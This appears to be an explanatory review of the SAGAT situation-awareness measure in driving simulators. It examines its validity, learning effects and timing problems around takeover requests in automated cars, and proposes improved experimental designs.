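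However, Moens and colleagues' recommendation does not independently confirm Endsley's results. They acknowledge that their evidence for SAGAT's validity comes from Endsley's own reviews, the 2021 meta-analysis and one from 2020, and they cite the statistical criticism by Bakdash and colleagues. In Endsley's favour, they note that these reviews summarise more than 200 studies by many different researchers. The data are therefore largely independent of Endsley, although she decided which results to count. Moens and colleagues also suspect that published studies use better queries than unpublished studies or everyday practice, in which case SAGAT's average sensitivity would be lower than the literature suggests.

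SAGAT's reliability, or the consistency of its scores, has received much less attention. One of the 14 reviews looked at five SAGAT studies and found evidence of reliability in only two, where it was positive but of low quality. Another review reported a study of nursing students in which Cronbach's alpha ranged from .373 to .723. This statistic is high when people who do well on one question also tend to do well on the others, and researchers often want a value of at least .70.

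A low alpha is less worrying for SAGAT than for a personality questionnaire. A driver can know exactly what is ahead and nothing about what is behind, so answers about the two need not agree. A low alpha may reflect such uneven knowledge, or it may mean that the questions were confusing and participants guessed. Testing the same people twice in comparable situations would help distinguish the two explanations, but the only such evidence Endsley cited in the 1990s came from the four people mentioned above.

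Reviewers also disagree about whether SAGAT is intrusive. Endsley and a review of health care research found no harm to performance. A review of construction research called the method intrusive and described a study in which SPAM was less intrusive. Another review warned that freezes might affect both performance and awareness. Moens and colleagues think the reviewers probably meant different things by "intrusive", since some looked at performance and workload while others were concerned about changes in awareness or the disruption of real work. In some studies, participants complained about the interruptions even though the researchers measured no harm. Moens and colleagues conclude that concerns about performance have been partly resolved, but that more research is needed on whether SAGAT alters awareness.

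### Can people know more than they can report?

Even if memory lasts through the freeze, SAGAT can only measure explicit knowledge, which people are able to report. It misses implicit knowledge, which influences what people do without their being able to describe it. For example, a driver might stay in the middle lane because they have registered a car on the left, but SAGAT would score them as unaware of the car if they couldn't report it a moment later.

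Leo Gugerty, an American psychologist, investigated this in driving experiments published in 1997. Participants watched animated traffic on a computer screen from the driver's point of view. Gugerty measured their explicit knowledge by asking them to recall where nearby cars had been, and measured knowledge through behaviour by having them respond to hazards, for example by avoiding a car about to hit them. Participants who recalled the cars better also tended to handle the hazards better, and Gugerty found little sign of a separate store of implicit knowledge. Questions therefore appear to capture much of the knowledge drivers use about the positions of nearby cars.

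The result does not apply to everything a driver knows. People constantly make small steering corrections that they could not list, and asking about the last one would reveal little about how well they keep in lane. A correlation across participants also cannot show that any one person could report everything that guided a particular decision. SAGAT is therefore better suited to questions about other vehicles, signs and the state of the car than to questions about the feel of the steering.

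In 2015 Endsley replied to a broader set of criticisms in *Situation Awareness Misconceptions and Misunderstandings*, arguing that the critics had misunderstood the three-level model. Endsley rejected the idea that situation awareness is held entirely in working memory, which keeps a few items in mind for a short time. Experienced people also draw on long-term memory, which lets them recognise a familiar kind of situation and attach new details to it. This would explain how pilots could still answer questions after five minutes. The 2021 meta-analysis is consistent with this reply, since it found no support for a link between SAGAT scores and working memory.

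Wickens (2015), in *Situation Awareness*, strongly endorsed the concept and agreed with Endsley about the critics' errors, but linked the distinction between working and long-term memory to how fast a situation changes. On a motorway, a driver's knowledge that there are roadworks ahead stays accurate for minutes, and the driver can connect it with earlier experience of lane closures. The driver has to keep updating the gap to a car that gets 10 metres closer every second, so tracking it probably depends more on working memory. The finding that pilots' memories did not fade may therefore apply better to the roadworks than to the gap.

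Endsley's point about long-term memory explains why knowledge can survive a freeze, but it does not address knowledge that a person could never have put into words. Gugerty's experiments are more relevant to that objection, but they tested people who had been following the traffic on the screen before the questions came, not drivers who had just looked up from a book. If such a driver answers a question about a car wrongly, this shows only that the driver could not report the car, which may still have influenced what the driver did.

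## What did Franz and colleagues find in a highly automated vehicle?

The driver of a highly automated car may have had little to do for some time before a freeze, unlike the people Endsley and Gugerty tested. Merat and Jamson (2009), in *Is Drivers' Situation Awareness Influenced by a Fully Automated Driving Scenario?*, had asked how automation affects situation awareness. Franz, Haccius and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluation of the SAGAT method for highly automated driving*, asked whether SAGAT is suitable for measuring it. Experimenters often used SAGAT in driving simulators, but Franz and colleagues knew of no earlier review of whether it suits semi-automated or highly automated vehicles.

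*Human Vehicle Interaction to Support Driver's Situation Awareness in Automated Vehicles*, a systematic review, found that SAGAT and a self-rating questionnaire were the most frequently used techniques for assessing situation awareness.

At the Technical University of Darmstadt in Germany, 45 participants drove in a simulator on four days, each a week apart. They drove a manual car and a car with a highly automated driving concept called Conduct-by-Wire. Franz and colleagues found "only little differences" between the two driving modes overall. They also found a significant learning effect and concluded from it that drivers learn the cues relevant to SAGAT. Their abstract gives no scores or list of queries, so it doesn't show how small the differences were or how much the participants improved.

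### Giving orders to a car

Franz's doctoral thesis, *Entwicklung und Evaluation eines Interaktionskonzepts zur manöverbasierten Führung von Fahrzeugen* (2014), describes Conduct-by-Wire, a system that came out of two projects funded by the German Research Foundation. The driver orders a manoeuvre, such as changing to the left lane or turning right at the next junction, and the car carries it out. The driver can also set the speed, the gap to the vehicle ahead (from 1 to 2.5 seconds) and a position slightly left or right of the middle of the lane. Without an order, the car follows the road, and brakes, stops and sets off again by itself. The driver has to watch the car and step in if it makes a mistake. Braking or turning the steering wheel switches the system off.

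Drivers order manoeuvres through an interface called pieDrive. In the version that Franz tested, a head-up display shows the available manoeuvres as slices of a semicircular menu over the driver's view of the road. The driver puts a finger on a touchpad in the armrest, slides it towards a slice and lifts it to give the order. While the finger is still on the pad, the display previews the path the car would take.

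In the motorway scene, a Conduct-by-Wire car would brake behind the van on its own. To overtake, the driver would order a lane change to the left. The car would detect the faster vehicle coming up in that lane and wait for a gap, cancelling the lane change if none appeared within 10 seconds. So the driver has to notice the van and decide to change lanes, but the car checks whether the gap is large enough.

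Someone who uses Conduct-by-Wire as intended monitors the situation without steering, unlike a driver who reads a book until a takeover request comes. In the terms of Merat, Seppelt and colleagues, this person is on the loop. By SAE's definitions, that makes the concept closer to Level 2 than to Level 3. The project's members did not agree on a label. A 2011 paper that Franz co-wrote called the concept highly automated, but Geyer (2013) called it partly automated in the title of another thesis from the project.

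The 2015 abstract mentions neither takeover requests nor non-driving tasks. In the thesis, Franz had excluded changes between manual and manoeuvre-based driving and left non-driving tasks to future work. Schwindt and colleagues, also in Darmstadt, later used SAGAT in a study of takeovers.

### What do the small differences mean?

Similar scores in the two modes could mean the drivers were about equally aware in both, or that SAGAT failed to detect a real difference. Comparing a manual car with Conduct-by-Wire cannot show which explanation is right, because nobody knew beforehand how much the drivers' awareness should differ.

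The sample size also limits which differences a comparison like this can rule out. Suppose each of the 45 drivers answers one query in each mode. Nine are right only in the manual car, nine are right only with Conduct-by-Wire, and the other 27 are either right in both or wrong in both. The measured difference is zero, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about −18 to +18 percentage points. Averaging over many freezes and queries would narrow the interval.

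But averaging over different queries could also hide the kind of trade-off Endsley warns about. Drivers using Conduct-by-Wire don't have to judge the gap on the left, so their answers about it might get worse, while the time this frees for reading signs and checking mirrors might improve their other answers.

The thesis gives some idea of where drivers look in such a car. It reports a simulator study with the same schedule of four days, each a week apart, but with 20 drivers and no SAGAT scores. Some of these drivers may also have been among the 45 in the 2015 study, though neither source establishes this. Franz had usable gaze recordings from 14 drivers. On their first drives, they looked at the mirrors 2.0% of the time with pieDrive and 0.9% with ordinary controls, a significant difference. Franz attributed this to the driver's new job of monitoring the car. If these drivers took in what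 they saw, they may have known at least as much about the traffic behind them as they did when driving manually.

By the last drives, however, drivers looked at the road and the head-up display 88.4% of the time with pieDrive, compared with 96.2% with ordinary controls, and they looked more at the surroundings. Some participants changed much more than others. Franz suggested that drivers might be partly withdrawing from the driving task, but could not determine whether they were. If the drivers in the 2015 study changed in the same way, automation may have affected their awareness differently in the first week and the fourth, and an average over all four days would obscure the difference.

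I would not read the small differences as a failure of SAGAT, because they are plausible for drivers who had to keep watching the traffic. But an insensitive measure would also produce them, so they are not evidence that SAGAT works in these cars.

### What did the drivers learn?

Franz and colleagues attribute the learning effect to drivers working out which questions to expect in SAGAT. A driver who was asked about the left lane in the first week may check that lane more often in the second. Endsley's random selection of queries protects less against this if the same people return every week and gradually see most of the set.

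Such a driver would score higher because they really would know more about the left lane at the moment of the freeze. But they would no longer be typical of drivers who have never heard of SAGAT, the people the experiment is supposed to be about. Endsley's experiment with pilots did not rule out this possibility. If Franz and colleagues are right about the cause, their study is evidence that SAGAT can alter the awareness it measures, at least when people do it repeatedly.

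However, a rise in scores over four weeks could have other causes. Participants may have become quicker at understanding and answering the questions without looking at the road any differently, although enough practice freezes should limit this. They may also have got used to the simulator, where it takes time to learn to judge distances on a projected road or to find the mirrors. They may also have got better at using Conduct-by-Wire, which none of them could have known from everyday driving.

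The drivers in the thesis got much better at using the system. They had read an explanation of Conduct-by-Wire and pieDrive but had no practice drive. Of the nine junctions where they had to give an order, they went the wrong way at an average of 2.0 on the first short drive with pieDrive and 0.2 on the last. The time they needed to enter a manoeuvre fell from 1.05 to 0.78 seconds.

Franz counted 55 wrong turns in three of the pieDrive drives, and in 47 of them the driver had not entered a command. Franz thought these drivers had not fully understood which way the car would go by default. Once they understood this, they could better predict their own car's path, which is a real gain in level 3 awareness. A SAGAT query about where the car was heading would have detected this gain, even if the driver had never answered such a query before.

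Participants could also learn the route. On the short drives, Franz changed the other traffic from one day to the next but kept the roads the same, and acknowledged that this repetition might explain the low number of errors at the end. In such an experiment, a participant could answer a query about a speed limit from memory of the previous week, but would still need to look in the mirror to answer one about a car in the left lane. If scores rose mainly on queries about fixed features of the road, memory of the route would be the likely cause.

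Learning can also hide a difference between driving modes. Suppose drivers in the first week answer 75% of the queries correctly in the manual car and 60% with automation. By the fourth week they know what to look for and score 85% in both. The 15-point gap has disappeared, although drivers who had never seen the queries might still show it. This learning makes the small differences between modes harder to interpret, even if the experimenters balanced the order of the drives so that practice favoured neither mode.

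### Automation can raise awareness or lower it

Franz and colleagues' result is less surprising because automation doesn't always reduce awareness. De Winter, Happee and colleagues (2014) reviewed the experiments on this question in *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving on workload*. Adaptive cruise control keeps a set speed and a safe distance from the vehicle ahead, while the driver steers. In highly automated driving, as the reviewers used the term, the car also steers. They found that with either system, drivers can be more aware than in manual driving if they are motivated or instructed to look for things around them, but become less aware if they take up a non-driving task.

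So whether automation raises or lowers awareness depends on how drivers use the attention it frees. A Conduct-by-Wire driver may know more than a manual driver if they check the mirrors, or less if they gaze at the scenery. If a sample contains both kinds of driver, the average difference can be close to zero even though automation has changed almost everyone's awareness. An experimenter could look for this by checking whether the difference between each driver's scores in the two modes is related to where that driver looked.

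The review by de Winter and colleagues also suggests that comparing manual drivers with people reading during automated driving would have been more informative, because it gives a reason to expect lower awareness in the readers. Louw, Merat and Jamson (2015), in *Engaging with highly automated driving*, compared manual driving with automated driving in which people either watched the road or read on an iPad. The reading condition is close to what Level 3 allows. If SAGAT found no difference between readers and manual drivers just before a takeover, that would be much stronger evidence against the method than similar scores for manual driving and Conduct-by-Wire.

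### What would a decisive experiment need?

A test of SAGAT should include at least one condition in which drivers certainly know less. In *Assessing Situation Awareness while Driving with Automation* (2024), researchers from Würzburg and Singapore put 41 people through four conditions that they expected to produce different levels of awareness. One condition used a Level 2 system, and the other three used Level 3 systems. In one of the Level 3 conditions, the scenery was black while the car drove itself, so drivers could not know, for example, that a car was coming up on the left. If these drivers scored the same as manual drivers as soon as the scenery returned, SAGAT would be insensitive. If their scores clearly differed, a small difference between a manual car and Conduct-by-Wire would be easier to accept as real.

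To find out what people learn, the experimenter could divide them into two groups that drive on the same four days. One group answers the real queries every week, while the other practises with unrelated questions and sees the real queries only on the last day. Suppose the first group scores 80% on that day. If the second group also scores about 80%, both have probably improved through driving or getting used to the simulator and the freezes. If the second group scores only 60%, most of the first group's advantage comes from having seen the queries before. The experimenter could also save a few new queries for the last day and compare the first group's answers on the new and familiar queries.

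The study would need more data than one answer from each of 45 drivers. In the example where 18 of the 45 were right in only one mode, it would need about 154 drivers to narrow the confidence interval to ±10 percentage points. Several freezes per driver would reduce that number but also give each driver more chances to learn the queries. The experimenter should decide in advance what difference is too small to matter in practice.

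Finally, some drives would have to end in a takeover request, with the drivers reading or playing a game until it comes. A freeze during uneventful automated driving measures what drivers know about the road while they are effectively passengers, not how much of the scene they can take in during the seconds before they have to steer.

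## Which of SAGAT's own rules break after a takeover request?

In Schwindt and colleagues' takeover study, participants read on a phone or tablet for about ten minutes while the car drove itself. A sound and a visual signal then prompted them to take over, and a head-up display counted down until the automation switched off. Shortly before the countdown ended, the experimenters froze the simulation and asked 21 queries. The simulation then resumed, and participants had to drive through roadworks or past an accident.

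This procedure breaks several of Endsley's rules, which suit tasks the operator follows continuously, such as air combat. Each rule prevents a particular error, so breaking it matters only if that error can still occur after a takeover request.

### The freeze follows the request

Endsley's rule of freezing the simulation at random times keeps people from preparing for the questions, but a random freeze would rarely happen during a takeover. If the experimenter is interested in the eight seconds after the only request in a ten-minute drive, a single random freeze would fall within them in about one drive in 75.

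Tying the freeze to the takeover request does no harm the first time, because the driver looks up in response to the request, as they would on a real road. But a driver who has learned that questions follow requests may delay the takeover to look for answers, or keep glancing at the road while reading. Their score would then partly reflect preparation for the test.

Practice can cause this problem before the first real drive. Schwindt and colleagues' participants had already gone through an automated drive, a takeover request and a sample SAGAT, so they had reason to expect questions. Drivers need to practise answering queries, but they could do so during manual driving, with different queries, so that they first experience a takeover request combined with a freeze in the real run.

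If an experiment needs several takeovers per driver, some requests can come without a freeze and some freezes without a request. These decoy freezes make the questions harder to predict, but they may also keep the driver alert. *PADA-AD Test*, a description of a standardised test of takeover performance, recommends that all participants be out of the loop to a similarly high degree when the request comes. A driver who answered questions about the traffic two minutes earlier will probably look up from the book more often. Decoys are therefore safer in separate drives than shortly before a request. With these precautions, the timing problem can be fixed.

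### Drivers have seconds to build a picture

Endsley's informal rule is to wait three to five minutes before the first freeze so that participants can form a picture of the situation. Researchers studying takeovers want to know how that picture forms, so breaking this rule is harmless. They do have to give drivers enough time before the takeover request to lose the picture they had. Schwindt and colleagues allowed about ten minutes of reading. The simulator study in the UK Department for Transport's *Regaining Situational Awareness as a User in Charge* (2025) allowed only two to four minutes of automated driving, so some drivers may still have remembered the traffic they last saw.

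Awareness can change greatly within seconds of a takeover request, so a SAGAT score means little unless the researcher also reports when the freeze came. In *The effects of takeover request lead time on drivers' situation awareness*, Tan and Zhang (2022) let the drivers determine this moment. In their supervised online experiment, 31 people played a mobile game while a simulated car approached a motorway exit, and the experimenters measured their awareness when they pressed the space bar to take over. Each person did this 12 times, with time budgets from 6 to 60 seconds in random order.

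Freezing the simulation when drivers take over shows what they know as they resume control, which is important for safety. But their scores then depend on both how fast they learn and how long they choose to wait. If a new display leads drivers to take over after seven seconds instead of five, their scores may rise only because they have looked at the road for two more seconds. Freezing five seconds after every request would show whether the display helped them learn faster, although some drivers would already be steering by then and others would still be holding a phone. Researchers have to decide whether to measure what drivers know at takeover or how fast they learn it.

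The queries also have to make sense whenever the freeze comes. Tan and Zhang placed one car ahead in the participant's lane and another in the next lane. If either car was going to leave the motorway, it left at the last moment, so the same queries applied however long the participant waited.

Tan and Zhang varied the number of lanes, the side of the exit and the type of exit to stop participants carrying knowledge over from one drive to the next, but they tied the type of exit to the time budget. With budgets of 6, 10, 14, 18, 25 and 45 seconds, the car was in a lane that led only to the exit. With the other six, the car could either take the exit or stay on the motorway. Since the two types alternate as the budget increases, they are unlikely to explain a general rise in awareness with longer budgets, but they could distort a comparison between neighbouring budgets, such as 16 and 18 seconds.

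### Surprise wears off quickly

Endsley found 30 to 60 answers per query adequate for each design, and researchers usually collect them by freezing the simulation many times for the same people. But repeated takeovers soon stop surprising drivers. *Interruption Management in the Context of Take-Over-Requests in Conditional Driving Automation* (2022) reports that drivers on their second simulated drive postponed taking control and adapted to the time budget.

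Repetition is less of a problem for planned takeovers, because a driver who has entered a destination expects to leave the motorway at some point. Tan and Zhang had usable data from 30 participants, so they had at most 30 answers to each query at each time budget, which is the bottom of Endsley's range. The random order spread practice effects across the time budgets but did not remove them.

To study unexpected takeovers, researchers need more participants rather than more freezes. In *Rebuilding Drivers’ Situation Awareness During Take-Over Requests in Level 3 Automated Cars*, White, Large and colleagues (2019) assigned drivers to four groups and gave them an unexpected emergency request on the fourth day. They counted mirror checks instead of using SAGAT, but a freeze would fit the same design.

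Such a study would have to be large, with many more people than the 32 from whom Schwindt and colleagues had usable data. In the invented example about the car in the left lane, 60% of drivers answered correctly after automation and 85% after manual driving. If those were the true proportions, the experimenter would need about 49 drivers in each group, with one freeze each, for an 80% chance of a significant result. If the manual drivers' figure were 75%, the experimenter would need about 152 per group.

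The sampling problem can therefore be fixed for comparisons between groups, though only with considerable effort. It cannot be fixed for judging an individual driver, because one surprise takeover gives only one answer to each query, which the driver may have guessed, and a second takeover is no longer the same test.

*A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Direct Objective Measures of Situation Awareness* (Endsley, 2021) reports a sensitivity of 94% for SAGAT in studies that used the method as intended, with freezes during the scenario, enough participants and separate analysis of levels or queries. A takeover study that ends each drive with its only freeze and pools the answers may be less sensitive. But a single freeze per driver need not make a study insensitive, because 60 drivers with one freeze each provide as many answers as 20 drivers with three. The larger sample doesn't compensate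 completely, because with several freezes per driver, experimenters can test the same people in every condition and remove much of the noise caused by differences between them.

Ending the drive with a freeze is also less of a problem if the freeze comes during the takeover, because drivers then answer about a situation they are still in. If they were questioned after the event, they could use what they learned from how it ended. Both arguments are inferences, because the meta-analysis compared different studies and did not vary the number or position of freezes within one experiment.

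### The request changes what the driver needs to know

SAGAT queries should cover everything a person needs to know for the task. A Level 3 driver who is reading needs to know very little about the traffic, but the takeover request changes this at once. According to the Department for Transport, the driver must then perceive the surroundings (for example, by checking the mirrors), understand why the request came, and work out what to do next, such as braking or speeding up.

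What the driver needs to know also depends on the reason for the takeover. *Driver Situation Awareness for Regaining Control from Conditionally Automated Vehicles* (Tan and Zhang, 2024) reviews 34 empirical studies and examines the components of awareness for specific takeover events. At a motorway exit, the driver needs to know where the exit begins and whether the car is in the correct lane. At roadworks, they need to know which lane is closed and whether the next one is free. A query list written for one event may therefore miss something essential in another.

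The review also sorts 23 factors that influence awareness into four clusters: the task or system, the situation, the individual driver and the non-driving task. If one study has drivers read at roadworks and another has them play a game before an exit, a difference in SAGAT scores could come from any of the four clusters. The Department for Transport also found no consistent approach to measuring awareness during takeovers. Studies used driving performance, video of the driver's behaviour, gaze, physiological signals and self-ratings.

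Schwindt and colleagues designed their queries around the takeover and sorted the candidate queries into five categories: the driver's own car and the required behaviour, surrounding vehicles, traffic rules and signs, navigation, and the cause of the takeover request. Their examples include the driver's own speed and the need to change lanes, but not whether the automation was still in control.

That omission would matter because drivers can be wrong about whether they or the car is driving. *Towards Context-Aware Modeling of Situation Awareness in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2024) lists this mode confusion among the main challenges to awareness in Level 3 cars, since it can lead to inappropriate actions and late responses. An experimenter could ask, "Was the car still steering itself when the screen went blank?" and check the answer against the simulator's record.

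Queries written for takeovers can also reveal information to the driver. If a decoy freeze includes the question "Which lane is closed?", the driver learns that a closure may be coming. "Is there a reason to change lanes?" reveals less, provided that "no" is sometimes the right answer.

Even with a suitable list of queries, a driver cannot learn everything in a few seconds. Someone who checks the left-hand mirror and ignores the number of workers on the site may be using the time well, but an unweighted total score would not show it. Researchers can therefore fix the coverage problem only if they write queries for each type of takeover and analyse the important ones separately.

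Analyzing each query separately also requires caution. Schwindt and colleagues compared the answers to 21 queries in each of two scenarios with eight measures of takeover performance. That allows up to 336 correlations, of which about 17 would be significant at the 5% level by chance. They report only seven significant correlations, which chance alone could produce.

### The freeze gives drivers time to think

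When the simulation resumes, the cars are where they were before the freeze, but the driver has had several minutes to think. Schwindt and colleagues let their participants drive on after the freeze and recorded their braking, steering and collisions. Citing Endsley, they reasoned that an interruption of less than six minutes should not affect performance. In Endsley's experiments with pilots, however, the six-minute limit applied to memory, and later performance was unharmed after freezes of at most two minutes.

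Those experiments also tested mainly whether freezes harm performance, whereas a freeze during a takeover could improve it. A driver with one second left on the countdown might not yet have decided what to do. During the freeze, they can work out that the lane is closed and plan to brake. A query about whether they need to change lanes may even suggest what to do. When the simulation resumes, they may drive better than they would have without the freeze. A pilot in a long air battle gains less from a freeze, because the situation soon changes from the one they had time to consider.

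How a driver performs after the freeze cannot show how they would have managed an uninterrupted takeover. The driver's answers are not affected, because they are given before the drive resumes. The simplest fix is to end the drive at the freeze and measure performance in separate takeovers without a freeze.

Endsley's precaution is to keep half of the runs free of freezes. If each driver can be surprised only once, this means leaving half of the drivers uninterrupted. The researcher can then compare what the interrupted drivers knew with how the others drove, but cannot tell whether drivers who failed to notice a car on the left also pulled out in front of it. A second, similar takeover would provide both measures for each driver, but would surprise them less.

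Some researchers avoid the interruption by not using freezes. In *Optimal Time Intervals in Two-Stage Takeover Warning Systems*, drivers instead rated their own awareness after each trial. The researchers acknowledged that these ratings covered the whole takeover and could depend on what drivers remembered and how well they had performed. Without freezes, the researchers therefore could not tell what drivers knew at a particular moment.

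### Repairing the experiment

Researchers have tried several of the repairs, though not always with SAGAT. The others follow from the reasons behind Endsley's rules.

| Repair | What it is for | Tried or inferred |
|---|---|---|
| One surprise takeover per driver, in separate groups | Keeps the takeover unexpected | Tried by White and colleagues with mirror checks; adding a freeze is an inference |
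| Freezes at different fixed delays, in separate groups | Shows how awareness grows without repeated testing | Inferred |
| Takeovers without a freeze | Measures driving without extra time to think | Recommended by Endsley for SAGAT in general; giving them to a separate group is an inference |
| Decoy freezes without a request | Makes the questions harder to predict | Inferred |
| Different roads and exits | Limits what drivers can carry over between drives | Tried by Tan and Zhang |
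| Fresh queries at later takeovers | Limits the learning that Franz and colleagues reported | Inferred |
| Analysis query by query | Keeps important and trivial knowledge apart | Tried by Schwindt and colleagues |

Using different delays has a partial precedent. Tan and Zhang describe a 2017 experiment in which Lu and colleagues showed people motorway videos lasting 1 to 20 seconds and asked them to reproduce the traffic at the end. Viewing time varied, but participants did not have to take over.

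Several of the repairs could be combined to study the motorway scene. The request would come seven seconds before the car reaches the closed lane. Three groups of 50 drivers would each have a single freeze, two, four or six seconds after the request, which would end their drive. Another 50 drivers would take over without interruption. Comparing the frozen groups would show how knowledge of the car on the left grows. The uninterrupted group would show when drivers start to pull out and how often they do so in front of that car. If most uninterrupted drivers begin to steer after three seconds, but few of those frozen at four seconds know about the car, drivers are probably acting before they know enough.

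Each driver in this experiment has only one freeze, so the questions can't prepare anyone for a later one. The experimenter can therefore ask every driver all the important queries, which gives more answers than a random selection. The order should still be random, because one query can give a clue to another. A random order would also let the researcher compare early and late answers to find out whether a picture formed in two seconds fades faster than those Endsley's pilots built up over several minutes.

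### When nobody has to take over

All of these repairs are meant for someone who will soon be driving. The Department for Transport distinguishes cars that need a "user-in-charge", who must be able to take control when asked, from cars that can drive themselves without one. In the second kind of car, a passenger who does not know about a vehicle in the left lane is not putting anyone in danger.

*Human Vehicle Interaction to Support Driver's Situation Awareness in Automated Vehicles* treats awareness in fully automated cars mainly as a matter of confidence in the car. An experimenter would start with the passenger's goals, such as arriving at the right place or feeling safe, and ask the passenger why the car has stopped or whether it has detected a pedestrian. Random freezes would suit such a study, because no takeover request divides the journey into reading and driving. But a high score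 would be useful only if this knowledge helped passengers use the car or trust it to an appropriate degree.

Such cars may still need help from people elsewhere. The Department for Transport describes an operator, usually an organisation, that responds to alerts from vehicles without a user-in-charge. An employee who answers an alert may have to understand a scene they had not been watching. A SAGAT study of that employee would again have to time its freezes relative to the alert and measure situation awareness that is only beginning to form.

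## Do the scores behave as a measure of awareness should?

Even when the freeze is well timed, researchers have to check whether the percentage of right answers follows drivers' awareness. If it does, drivers who have looked at the road for longer should score higher, since they have had more chances to notice things. Drivers who score higher should also handle the takeover better on average. SAGAT scores did not fit either prediction well in experiments at the University of Twente in the Netherlands in 2013, and they did not fit the second well in Darmstadt ten years later.

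### Scores that fell as time grew

In traffic jams, a self-driving car may hand back control often and suddenly. In *The influence of time-criticality on Situation Awareness when retrieving human control*, van den Beukel and van der Voort (2013) gave drivers in a simulator different amounts of time to take over in congested traffic and measured how much awareness they gained. The drivers could retake control even when they had very little time, and they did so more successfully when they had gained more awareness. But one measure of awareness did not show the expected link with success.

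Hueting (2013), in *Retrieving vehicle control after automation*, compared SAGAT in a simulator experiment with the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), a questionnaire in which drivers rate their own awareness. The drivers were out of the loop until a critical situation arose, and those who had more time to respond had significantly fewer accidents. SART scores correlated with both the criticality of the situation and the number of successful takeovers, but SAGAT scores correlated with neither.

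The two experiments sound so similar that they may be the same one. If so, SAGAT was the measure that failed, and van den Beukel and van der Voort's positive finding rests on drivers' self-reports.

A third Twente study, Uhrmeister's *The validity of the SAGAT-questionnaire* (2013), started from an earlier study's finding that awareness went down as drivers got more time. The abstract does not name the earlier study, but it was probably van den Beukel and van der Voort's. The finding is strange because drivers are unlikely to know less about the traffic after looking at it for longer. *Situation awareness increases when drivers have more time to take over*, from SWOV, the Dutch institute for road safety research, describes a later simulator study of a Level 3 car in which awareness went up with more time.

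Uhrmeister suspected an invalid research design but did not name the flaw in the abstract. Several ordinary mistakes could have reversed the order of the scores. One would be to give every driver the longest period in the first drive and the shortest in the third. Suppose an unpractised driver scores 50% after the shortest period, each extra half-second of looking adds 5 points, and practice adds 10 points per earlier drive. The scores would then be 60% for the longest period, 65% for the middle one and 70% for the shortest, even though more time helped every driver.

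Traffic could have the same effect if it happened to be busier during the longer periods. So could the timing of the questions, which refer to the moment of the freeze. A car that a driver saw in the mirror at the start of a long period may be somewhere else by the freeze, so the driver answers wrongly about a car they did notice.

### What the redesign achieved

Uhrmeister's experiment put drivers into two situations, using periods of 1.25, 1.75 and 2.25 seconds for each. The simulation then stopped, and the drivers immediately answered SAGAT queries. Awareness was significantly higher after 2.25 seconds but did not differ significantly between the two situations, which makes it less likely that a peculiarity of one scene produced the effect of time.

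People typically look at about three points a second, so a 1.25-second period allows about four looks and a 2.25-second period about seven, or fewer if the driver first has to raise their head. In the motorway scene, four looks might cover the van, its brake lights and one mirror. SAGAT scores apparently reflected the difference a few more looks made, at least between the longest period and the shorter ones.

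Uhrmeister's result, from a bachelor's thesis, is what a working measure would produce, but it would be more convincing if it had come at the first attempt. Researchers who keep changing a design until they get the expected result will eventually get it even from a poor measure. The natural next step would be to repeat the same design with new drivers.

This test is also fairly easy to pass. People would answer a query about the colour of the van correctly more often after a longer look, even though they don't need to know its colour to avoid it. Rising scores show that SAGAT detects what people have picked up from the scene, but not that they have picked up what they need.

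The way SART is scored partly explains its link with time in Hueting's experiment, so its success there does not make it the better measure. The usual SART score goes down when drivers rate the situation as more demanding, and a driver with little time will probably do so whatever they know about the traffic.

The Twente group needed a trustworthy measure to compare displays and warnings. Van den Beukel (2016), in *Driving automation interface design*, later tested five ways of supporting drivers and found that coloured light around the edges of the windscreen and side windows was particularly helpful while drivers supervised the car. The difference between two displays may have a smaller effect than an extra second of looking, so a measure that does not detect the effect of that second is poorly suited to choosing between displays.

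### Giving important knowledge more weight

Schwindt and colleagues hoped to make SAGAT better at predicting takeover performance. They objected that an ordinary total weights all knowledge equally, so knowing the colour of a roadside billboard, for example, counts as much as knowing what the vehicle ahead is doing. If including such trivial knowledge makes the total less predictive, a score that gives more weight to important queries should predict performance better.

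The 78 people in their online survey read a short written description of the scenario and rated the importance of each item on a six-point scale, which has no middle option. The researchers discarded the answers of people who had misunderstood the description, removed outliers, and put each item's average rating on a common scale. They then squared these averages, which gives higher-rated items relatively more weight. On a scale from 0 to 1, an item rated 0.9 gets a weight of 0.81 and an item rated 0.5 gets 0.25, so the first counts more than three times as much as the second instead of not quite twice.

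These weights reflect what people think matters when they have time to imagine a takeover. The simulator study was supposed to test whether the same knowledge helps a driver who has eight seconds to take over.

The 32 drivers with usable data were 25 men and 7 women, with an average age of about 35. Each drove both scenarios, roadworks and an accident, in a fixed simulator with a 360-degree view, and the order varied. The 21 queries in each scenario came from high, medium and low bands of importance. The eight measures of performance were the number of collisions, the time to takeover, and the maximum and the variability of steering angle, acceleration and deceleration.

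Weighting raised the average score significantly at the roadworks, from 45.8% to 55.8%, but not at the accident.

Both totals come from the same answers, and the weighted one is higher whenever drivers do better on the queries that carry more weight. The higher figure therefore doesn't mean that weighting made the measure more accurate. Dropping every difficult query could raise the score even further. At the roadworks, drivers answered 71% of the high-importance queries correctly, 71% of the medium ones and 14% of the low ones. If each band had seven queries, hypothetical weights of 3, 2 and 1 would raise the score from 52% to about 62%. At the accident, the figures were 71%, 50% and 43%, and the same weights would raise the score by only about 5 points.

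The significance test was also not quite right. Its 62 degrees of freedom would be correct for 64 separate people, but the same 32 drivers supplied both totals. A paired test, based on the difference between each driver's two totals, would have suited the data better, but it would still have shown only that drivers gave more right answers to the important queries.

### Did drivers know what mattered?

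The gap between 71% and 14% seems to support SAGAT as a measure of awareness. People with only a few seconds should look first at what matters, and the scores fit that pattern. Schwindt and colleagues concluded that drivers turn to the most important information first, then the moderately important, then the rest.

Some queries are easier than others regardless of attention, though. A driver guessing whether a lane change is necessary would be right half the time, but would rarely guess the number of workers on the site. If the important queries tend to have fewer possible answers, drivers will do better on them even if they looked at everything equally. The experimenters also can't tell from one freeze per takeover in what order drivers learned things. The freeze would have had to come earlier for some drivers than for others.

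The results by topic have the same weakness. In both scenarios, the typical driver got none of the navigation queries right, such as the time left to the destination. At the accident, drivers knew most about the cause of the takeover request, with a median of 75% correct. At the roadworks, they knew most about the surrounding vehicles, with a median of 50%, compared with only 40% for the cause. Schwindt and colleagues suggest that roadworks are more familiar and less dangerous, and that the roadworks scenario had more traffic to track. These are reasonable guesses, but the queries about the cause also differed between the scenarios.

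### No link with the takeover

Neither the weighted nor the unweighted total score correlated with any of the eight performance measures in either scenario, so Schwindt and colleagues could not say which was the better measure of awareness.

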